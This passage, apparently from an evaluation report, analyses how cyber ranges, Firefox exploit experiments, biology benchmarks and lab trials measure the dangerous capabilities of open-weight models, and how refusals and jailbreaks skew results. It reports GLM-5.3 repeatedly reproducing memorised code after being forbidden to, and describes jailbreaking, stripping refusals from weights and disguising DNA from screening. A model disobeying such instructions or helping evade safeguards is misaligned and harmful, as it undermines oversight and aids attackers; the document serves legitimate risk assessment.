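Kimi K3's result would not be surprising for a model with a success rate of either 2% or 30%. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would produce at least one success in about 18% of such tests, and a model that succeeds 30% of the time would produce no more than one success in about 15% of them.

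A 95% confidence interval is the range of rates reasonably compatible with a result. The intervals below use the exact binomial method, which suits small samples.

| Successes in ten runs | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | 0.25% to 45% |
| 2 | 3% to 56% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 7 | 35% to 93% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |

So Kimi K3 might complete this range almost half the time or almost never. The two best closed-weight models in the institutes' earlier tests completed it in six and seven out of ten runs. The difference between one success and six could still be due to chance. If two equally good models had seven successes between them in 20 runs, the split would be at least that uneven about 6% of the time. The average number of steps completed is better evidence that Kimi K3 is weaker, because it includes the progress made in unfinished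 runs.

However, a reader who saw only the average would not know that Kimi K3 carried out the whole attack in one run. If ten runs average 17 steps, about half the attack, and one of them reached all 32, the other nine averaged about 15. The successful run matters because an attacker who can make several attempts needs only one success.

At a true rate of 10%, seven attempts would give a 52% chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts a 90% chance. If the rate were 0.25%, the bottom of the interval, 22 attempts would give only about a 5% chance. A defender would therefore learn far more from additional runs than from a second decimal place on the average. These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but in a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

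### Stronger models in the autumn

Kimi K3 was also the first open-weight model to solve any part of CyScenarioBench in Irregular's tests. No publicly evaluated model had done so by the end of 2025, and closed-weight models began doing so in early 2026. Kimi K3 solved none of the open-ended research tasks in FrontierCyber, although it made partial progress.

In October, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. The two sets of scenarios differed, so the comparison is only approximate.

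Counting a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once also affects the comparison. A model with a 20% chance on each attempt has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. This measure is useful for judging what a persistent attacker could achieve, while an average success rate is a better guide to reliability. One tester's "at least once" figure is therefore not comparable with another tester's average.

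Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 was a large advance but disagree about how close it came to the closed-weight models. 日本時事新聞 reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, which supports the jump that Z.ai had published. In tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Anthropic's own Mythos in 14%. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the closed-weight models, and Barry puts it six to seven months behind.

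A gap like the one between 12% and 14% would often arise by chance with 100 attempts per model, but almost never with 10,000. Even a real two-point gap on one set of tasks would be compatible with a lag of several months, because the lag also depends on how fast closed-weight models were improving.

### AISI's harder ranges

The Last Ones has become less useful for comparing the strongest models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten attempts and AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

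On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three of them. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. Mythos 5 came out in June and was, in AISI's view, at the closed-weight frontier that month. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore trailed the frontier by about four months at its release and five when its weights were published. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July, while the models that anyone can download have become more skilled.

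One of the new ranges, Doing Life, simulates a small company that has followed basic security advice. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that every machine has real-time antivirus software, the weaker login methods are disabled, and network traffic is cryptographically signed. Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro worked with the same agent software and security tools and had no internet access. AISI disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, through an API.

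Kimi K3.1 Pro completed Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The intervals for three and two successes overlap almost entirely, so the difference doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is the better model, and it could be considerably worse. There is a stronger case that the two are comparable, because their results were close on all three ranges.

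Faisal reports a cost of about $42 per successful run. An attacker could spend more than that, because seven of the ten attempts failed. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each success would cost about $140. Either amount is much less than a skilled human would be paid for the same work.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said it tried to limit these skills by removing hacking data before it released the weights. The removal may have had some effect, since the model might have done even better in AISI's test without it. But AISI's result shows that a developer's account of such a measure cannot replace a test of the finished model.

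Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. A week earlier, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) had reported that both of those closed-weight models solved it in every run that finished, with their cyber safeguards disabled. *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

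Open-weight models had caught up with the closed-weight models of June, but by December, newer closed-weight models could reliably complete a cyber range that Kimi K3.1 Pro could not. Someone who read only the headline of the Kimi study might miss this gap.

### Working exploits for Firefox

Benchmarks and ranges use prepared targets, but Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on current versions of the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of its security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. An attacker who recognises a fix in the public code has a short time, called the patch gap, to exploit the flaw before users get the update.

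*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 was asked to build a web page that could take a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the visitor opened the page. The model received the Firefox version, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of release. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and it then worked without help. Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model first had to work out which changes fixed security flaws.

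It succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate flaw that nobody had made public. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

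The experiment is stronger evidence of real-world danger than an ExploitBench score in several respects. GLM-5.3 had to choose which flaw to attack, whereas ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw. The browser had all its normal protections, and nobody had checked in advance that an attack was possible. The result is also directly useful to defenders because it shows browser makers that a two-day delay between publishing a fix and delivering it can be too long.

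The experiment is weaker evidence in other respects. It covered one model and mainly one target, whereas a benchmark gives many models the same tasks and so can rank them. The six successes are also not independent. Versions 156.0 and 156.0.1 share most of their code, and a single flaw that remains in several versions can be used to attack all of them. Six out of six therefore does not support the confidence interval that six independent trials would.

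The $1,000 figure also leaves out preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic offline environment for the model to test its attacks in. The six successful attacks account for only about $6,000 of that. A real attacker would need some of the same preparation but could reuse it for each new version, which would lower the average cost each time.

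Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about another $100,000 on them. The researchers do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

In an earlier related experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, the closed-weight model Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox patches. This doesn't show that GLM-5.3, with six out of six, was better at the task, because Anthropic counted patches and Epoch AI counted browser versions. An attacker who can choose among several patches needs only one to work. If each of five patches had an independent 44% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about 95%.

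### Why a score can be too low

Testers seldom get the best possible performance from an open-weight model. AISI says its July set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its methods to them. Agent software that suits one model may handicap another, and an attacker has time to find out what works.

The software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports two tests by companies that make such software. In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, level with some closed-weight set-ups, while Claude Opus in Graphistry's specialised software solved 35. In Semgrep's test of finding a common access-control flaw, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code at 37% and 28%, while Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between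 53% and 61%. Both companies had an interest in their products doing well. The results rank set-ups rather than models, and they don't isolate the effect of the software because the model and the software often changed together.

Further training can raise the score much more. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, although the two share a base model. The weights that Z.ai published in June could therefore already be trained to that level, but no test of GLM-5.2 as released could have measured this. Few attackers could repeat such a large training effort, but some states and companies could. A released model's score is best read as a minimum for what well-resourced people could get from it.

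Token limits can also cut a model off early. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI found performance on its ranges was still rising at 100 million tokens. A fixed limit also allows fewer actions for models that write at length before each one.

More tokens do not always change the comparison, however. When AISI reran its short-task test with all 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens, 20 times the original, each open-weight model still matched the same closed-weight ones. The best way to check whether a larger budget would help is to plot progress against tokens. A model that is still progressing at the limit would probably have gone further with more tokens, but they are less likely to help if its progress stopped long before, as when it is stuck on one step.

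### Why a score can be too high

The Last Ones has no defenders, which makes it easier to attack than most real company networks. AISI's December ranges partly address this limitation, because Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes succeeded in them despite antivirus software and other basic defences. Those successes are still weak evidence of how it would perform against a large organisation whose staff investigate alarms and shut out intruders.

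The stages of an attack also differ in difficulty. According to KrASIA, Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at reviewing code and at finding and confirming flaws than at deep exploitation or complete operations. A high score for finding flaws therefore does not show that a model can carry out the later stages.

Contamination is harder to detect. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Pogorelec reports that the model had memorised much of the original code, and that code reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes as support for a conclusion the model had already reached. Comparing a program with a remembered clean copy is much easier than finding an unknown flaw in unfamiliar code.

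Cutting off internet access does not remove this advantage, because the knowledge is in the weights. Telling the model not to use it may not help either. In separate tests, Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce code from memory, and the model repeatedly did so anyway. Irregular has seen memorised code help closed-weight models too, so contamination does not necessarily distort comparisons between open-weight and closed-weight models. But it can make the scores of both overstate how well they would do on private software that was not in their training data.

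The Firefox experiment is less open to this objection. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and the fixes it exploited had not reached users in September and October, so it is very unlikely to have learned them in training. It may well have memorised much of Firefox's older code, but a real attacker using it on Firefox would have the same advantage.

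## Reading the results of biology tests

Most cyber tests have a clear end point because the exploit either runs or fails. Biology tests have no equivalent because they can cover only the safer parts of weapons work, such as knowledge of laboratory methods, design tasks on a computer and harmless laboratory procedures. Open-weight models now outscore typical experts on the knowledge tests. Whether they help an untrained person in a laboratory is much less certain, and the largest trial of this used models from mid-2025.

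### How the written tests work

The biology part of WMDP, the public benchmark of weapons-related knowledge, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Each has four possible answers, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%. The questions cover concepts and background knowledge rather than laboratory practice.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has developed harder tests of practical knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers laboratory methods and failed experiments in virology but excludes explicitly hazardous material. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory work. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons.

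Each question in these three tests lists several statements, usually between four and ten. The model must select all the correct statements and no others, and gets no partial credit. Guessing rarely works, because ten statements allow 1,023 different selections.

This scoring makes good models look worse than they are. If a question has seven statements and a model judges each one correctly with independent probability q, its chance of getting the whole question right is q^7.

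| Statements judged correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 80% | 21% |
| 85% | 32% |
| 90% | 48% |
| 95% | 70% |

A model that judges nine in ten statements correctly may therefore score about 50%. The table is only a rough guide, because real statements differ in difficulty and some depend on each other.

Question format explains why scores on different tests look so far apart. On Meta's private questions about laboratory work with harmful agents, its Code World Model scored 69.5% when there was one correct answer and 28.7% when there were several, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. WMDP uses the first format and VCT the second, so a model that scores 80% on WMDP and 25% on VCT has not necessarily shown a weakness in virology.

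World-Class Biology (WCB), the set of advanced research problems that Reflection gave Beam, has 96 questions with free-form answers. Three AI models judged each answer against an expert's explanation and marking scheme, and the majority decided. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists the judges as Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, all of which were also among the 13 models tested. If a judge favours answers written in its own style, it could raise its own score a little, although it has only one of the three votes. The exact-match tests don't have this problem.

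### What the expert scores mean

SecureBio gives reference scores of 33% on MBCT and 31% on HPCT, just above the median for expert biologists who answered only questions in their own fields. On the text-only part of VCT, experts scored about 21%. On WCB, the reference score is 14%, just above the average for biologists with doctorates.

The experts were given questions matched to their fields, while the models had to answer every question, so the humans had an advantage. However, the reference scores describe a typical expert working on a test, not the best experts or a team whose members correct each other's mistakes.

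The text-only versions also don't measure visual skills that virologists often need, such as judging whether cells look healthy. Reflection used 107 of the 279 questions in VCT because the other 172 require images.

Models began to beat experts on some of these tests in early 2025. OpenAI's o3, a closed-weight model, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Before then, a developer could cite a below-expert score as evidence that a model posed little risk, but that is no longer possible for most current models.

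### Results for Code World Model and Kimi K2.5

Meta tested Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters, against three open-weight models that were already available. The figures below are percentages from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*.

| Test | Experts | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | – | 78.1 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 86.3 |
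| MBCT | 33.0 | 32.7 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 47.4 |
| HPCT | 31.0 | 31.2 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 48.1 |
| VCT, text only | 22.0 | 23.8 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 40.7 |
| BioLP-Bench | – | 17.7 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 25.0 |

Code World Model scored about as well as the experts, and gpt-oss-120b scored well above them. The scores on MBCT, HPCT and VCT have margins of error of about six to nine points, so many of the smaller differences mean little. Code World Model came second on BioLP-Bench, which tests whether models can find the mistake that would ruin a laboratory procedure. This is a small exception, since it generally scored no higher than the other models.

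These results support Meta's claim that the model, as released, added little to the biological knowledge people could already download. They don't show what the model could do after further training. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of the assessment because it assumed the attacker would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak for an open-weight model, since one expert can modify the model and publish the new version for everyone else to use.

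The comparison models also set a fairly high standard. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of o3 on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting in OpenAI's pre-release worst-case tests.

Meta's comparison leaves out closed-weight models, but *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) includes them. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation. The independent evaluation found that the model's dual-use capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were released only one or two months before Kimi K2.5. This suggests a shorter lag than the four to seven months that AISI measured for GLM-5.2 in cyber, but "similar" is a looser standard than a matched score, and dual-use capability covers more than biology. Kimi K2.5 also refused far less often than the closed-weight models.

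### Results for Beam, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Reflection's November 2026 results cover stronger models. The table gives percentages from the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Kimi K3 | Highest of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 33.0 | 48.5 | 59.3 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) |
| WCB | 14.0 | 37.9 | 47.9 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) |
| VCT, text only | 21.1 | 52.0 | 50.5 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) |
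| HPCT | 31.0 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 (Beam) |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on MBCT and HPCT. The lowest HPCT score was 48.3%, about the same as the highest in Meta's table. Beating the expert reference on these tests is now normal for a strong open-weight model, so it no longer distinguishes one release from another.

The ranking is less certain than the comparison with experts. HPCT has only 100 questions, so a score of 61% has a margin of error of up to about ten points. Reflection ran the test three times, which reduces the effect of variation in a model's answers but not the effect of which questions the test happens to include. Beam's 30-point lead over the expert reference is much larger than the margin of error, but only one point separates the top five models.

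Kimi K3 had the highest score on two of the four tests. A reader who generalised from its weaker cyber results in the July assessment by UK AISI and CAISI would have underestimated it in biology. Reflection did not test Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in the same month as the Beam report.

Cyber and biology capabilities can also grow separately. GLM-5.3 improved sharply in cyber, but on VCT it scored below the two models that tied for third with 52%, while GLM-5.2 came first. The margin of error is too wide to conclude that GLM-5.3 is worse at virology than GLM-5.2, but the results show no improvement like the one in cyber. A large rise in cyber skill is therefore not good evidence of a similar rise in biology.

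### Design tasks and plans on paper

Reflection's two agent tasks used ten DNA sequences each. In the task of dividing sequences into fragments, Beam succeeded in 23 of its 28 completed attempts and ranked eleventh of 13 models. Three models, including GLM-5.2, succeeded every time. Eleven models solved all ten sequences at least once, so the task is now too easy to separate the best models.

Disguising sequences from DNA suppliers' screening was harder. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%, and Beam averaged 27.9%. Beam's score rose to 51.6% when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each sequence. Beam could sometimes do the task fairly well but was unreliable, and a user without expertise might not recognise the better attempt. Reflection ordered no DNA and used local screening tools, so the scores don't show whether a design would pass a real supplier's checks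 or work in a laboratory.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have beaten the median human expert at both kinds of task and at writing instructions for laboratory robots. Computer tasks like these may therefore be less of an obstacle to an attacker than the physical work.

In Reflection's planning trial with 20 novices, an expert graded the finished plans on 14 weighted criteria. The ten people with Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 and the ten with Beam averaged 0.4, but eight Kimi K3 users and nine Beam users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

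Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot establish this, because both groups had a model and nobody worked with only the internet. It is also too small to show how often a novice might do well. One high score among ten people is compatible with a true rate from 0.25% to 45%, by the same calculation used for Kimi K3's one success on the cyber range.

The high score deserves more attention than the group's median of zero, because a misuse assessment also has to consider the unusual user who gets much further than the typical one. Nobody tried the plan in a laboratory, so it may still have been useless in practice.

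### Novices working on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks that included VCT, MBCT and HPCT. It reports that models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about a 3.4-fold increase. It also describes the assisted group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

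In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices using AI models outperformed experts with internet access on three of the four tests the experts had taken. The models often did better alone than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

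The exception was a long-form virology task, on which the assisted group scored 0.534 and the internet group 0.582. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect this removed the need to search the literature, where a model would have helped. A model may therefore add little for someone who already has the right paper.

### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested whether models also help with physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

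Participants attempted five tasks that resemble parts of the process for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was success in three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
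| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Models made no significant difference to the main outcome, but very few people succeeded in either group. The 95% interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

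Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures point to a modest benefit. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. A statistical model that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. It still makes a very large average effect, such as a fivefold increase, unlikely for these participants and models.

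Most of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The trial also gave them a working laboratory, an inventory that contained the right materials, and separate tasks instead of one continuous project. Someone working alone would face more obstacles, so the success rates in both groups probably overstate what a novice could achieve outside the trial.

Other conditions may have made the models look less useful. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models and had no access to them outside the sessions. Around 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model diagnose a failing experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

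### Does the laboratory protect us?

One reading of the trial is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing the work. If so, a model could pass any written test and still not enable a novice to succeed. The result surprised experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), who had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, reports that several people lowered their risk estimates afterwards.

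Researchers at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later found another cause in the participants' conversations with the models. They report that the models often gave wrong advice, including on which DNA fragments to use and how to join them (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem in the DNA assembly task, where participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

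This weakens the trial as evidence of a lasting barrier. A better model can correct bad advice, but a lack of manual skill would hold novices back whatever model they used. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Only another laboratory trial could show whether better advice produces more successes. SecureBio also develops the written tests whose relevance is in dispute, so it has some stake in the answer.

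*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that lab inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The argument draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience rather than an experiment. The trial offers some support, since basic skills seem easier to acquire than many people assumed. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a model, far more than the researchers had expected. But combining several skills remained hard, and only one in 15 of that group completed all three core tasks.

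### Old models and trained users

The trial's models included o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in its last weeks. All were closed-weight models, so the trial did not directly test any model that people can download. By December 2026, the trial was also more than a year old.

Current open-weight models are probably stronger in biology than several of the models in the trial. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on practical biology knowledge, and GLM-5.2 scored about 16 points higher on VCT in Reflection's tests than gpt-oss-120b did in Meta's. Reflection and Meta used slightly different versions of VCT, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, anyone who cites the trial as evidence about a late-2026 open-weight model is probably relying on results from weaker models.

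The trial also provides little evidence about trained people. An expert can spot a wrong answer, ask a sharper question and carry out the advice, so even an unreliable model may be useful to them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that specialists in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Such people need less help than a novice to reach a dangerous level. However, METR warns that studies of expert teams will be harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

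More frequent trials would make the evidence less dated. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is between METR's cost estimates for two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million), but it took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR therefore proposes a trial about every six months, with written tests for each model released in between.

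That plan suits closed-weight models, whose developers can tighten safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. METR acknowledges that the plan doesn't work for releases that nobody can reverse. An open-weight model would need its trial before release. At least some kinds of trial can be done then. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison between a pre-release model and the internet, with 527 usable "red teams" of non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models, but it released Beam without one.

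### What a missing biology test hides

Outsiders can often fill a gap in cyber testing soon after a release. For example, several outside testers had cyber results for GLM-5.3 within about nine weeks after its weights were published. Outsiders with access to the question sets can run written biology tests just as quickly, but those tests don't resolve the main uncertainty, and a laboratory trial takes far longer.

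Events also reveal cyber capability faster than biological capability. Cyberattacks are common, many leave traces, and companies can compare one month with the next. Suppose defenders normally record 100 attacks of some kind each month. If attacks occur independently, chance alone would usually move that number by about ten, so defenders would notice a rise to 200 immediately. Investigators might not learn which model the attackers had used, but they would know something had changed.

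Serious biological attacks are so rare that the same comparison would take decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. If, for illustration, the chance rose from 1% to 2% a year, the chance of three years without an outbreak would fall only from 97% to 94%, so three years without one would be almost no evidence of whether the risk had doubled.

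A dangerous capability can thus go unnoticed for much longer when a biology test is missing than when a cyber test is missing. The first clear evidence from outside the laboratory might be an outbreak, and by then people could have been copying and modifying the model for years.

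## Separating what a model can do from what it refuses

A tester who counts refusals as wrong answers on cyber and biology tests will underestimate a capable model that often refuses. Reporting only that a model seldom refuses can have the opposite effect, because readers may conclude that it is dangerous even if its answers are useless.

A chart in OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) counts a refusal as a failure. It shows how several models scored on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. Other models also refused, but the researchers worked around those refusals before scoring them, so the gpt-oss score reflected willingness while the others reflected knowledge. After OpenAI trained gpt-oss to comply and gave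 it extra training in biology, it beat the expert baseline of about 20% and did roughly as well as the other open-weight models.

### How refusals distort a results table

Suppose three models each answer the same 100 dangerous questions.

| Model | Refused | Right | Wrong | Capability score | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 40% |
| B | 0 | 30 | 70 | 30% | 100% |
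| C | 0 | 5 | 95 | 5% | 100% |

A table with only the capability scores would make A and B look equally able, although A correctly answered three-quarters of the questions it tried and B fewer than a third. If the table had only the compliance rates, B and C would look equally dangerous, although B gave six times as many right answers as C.

A reader who knows both the score and the refusal rate can work out how far the refusals might have lowered the score. Call the score s and the share of questions refused r. If the model would have got every refused question wrong, its score without refusals would still be s. If it would have got them all right, its score would be s + r. So

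s ≤ score without refusals ≤ s + r

For model A, the range is 30% to 90%. gpt-oss refused everything on OpenAI's long-form test, so its range was 0% to 100% and its score of 0.0 contained no information about what the model knew.

A common shortcut is to drop the refused questions and calculate s / (1 − r), which gives 75% for model A. This assumes the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, but models tend to refuse the most sensitive questions, which may also be the hardest.

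The shortcut can also recover a refusal rate that a developer did not state. Reflection gave two scores for Beam on advanced biology problems, 37.9% with refusals counted as wrong and 39.8% with them left out. The ratio of these scores implies that Beam refused about 5% of the questions. If it had answered every question, it would have scored between 38% and 43%.

These calculations work only if the refusal rate and the score come from the same questions and the same version of the model. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows how easily a reader can mix the two up.

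### CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI measured capability and safeguards separately, and it set up the closed-weight US models differently for each.

| Models | Capability tests | Safeguard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-weight US models | External safeguards off, trained-in refusals on | External safeguards on, as for the public |
| GLM-5.2 | Trained-in refusals on, nothing added | Trained-in refusals on, nothing added |

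GPT-5.5's cyber scores come from a version that the public can't use, while its refusal results come from the public version. Taken together, the scores and refusal results describe a combination that no user has access to.

For GLM-5.2, the two sets of results do belong together. It refused none of ten exploit-development tasks from ExploitBench, so refusals probably did little to lower its score on the full benchmark of 41 tasks. But ten tasks is a small sample, and by the calculation used earlier for zero successes in ten runs, the true refusal rate could be as high as 31%.

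CAISI reports the result of this refusal test as the average number of messages a model completed before it began to refuse or its safeguards blocked it, out of a maximum of 300. A high number means the safeguards did little, but on the capability chart for the same benchmark it means the model is good at building exploits. Anyone who copies a figure labelled "ExploitBench" into a summary needs to check which chart it came from.

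Unlike the exploit tasks, the 30 openly malicious requests were each a single message about a topic such as planning an attack, sabotage or evading defences. CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose because many cyber tasks are dual-use, meaning that an attacker and a defender might ask for the same thing. Refusing these requests is therefore clearly not overcautious. However, the stated purpose also makes the requests easy to recognise, and a real attacker can leave it out.

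CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent help with cyber offence when a request has no overtly malicious framing. The difference in framing is the most likely explanation for the two results, but the exploit tasks also involved tools and many steps, and the model might refuse less in that setting however the request is worded. Giving the model the same tasks with and without a stated malicious purpose would separate the two causes.

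A jailbreak can also make a model comply more often without making its answers more useful. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model with the malicious cyber requests and selected the one that worked best. Because compliance alone doesn't show whether a reply is useful, it also measured how detailed the replies were. For GLM-5.2, even the best jailbreak tended to make the replies less detailed.

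In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models, both with and without a jailbreak. It answered them less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. Neither CAISI nor Reflection measured how many of the sensitive questions GLM-5.2 could answer correctly. Its top score on practical virology in Reflection's tests makes it more likely that some of its answers were correct, but the virology questions exclude explicitly hazardous material.

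### Why the results are a lower bound

CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they measure how easily people can misuse the model "through prompting alone". Anyone who has the weights can use the same prompts and can also alter the model so that it stops refusing. CAISI also used only public jailbreaks, and an attacker could develop better ones for a particular model. Misuse is therefore at least as easy as the results suggest, and probably easier.

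A refusal rate therefore means different things for closed-weight and open-weight models. Attackers who use a closed-weight model through its developer's service usually can't change its weights, so testing prompts comes fairly close to covering what they can try. For an open-weight model, the test applies only to people who use the weights unaltered. GLM-5.2 is better than other Chinese models at refusing biology questions, but that advantage would disappear if someone removed the refusals from all of them.

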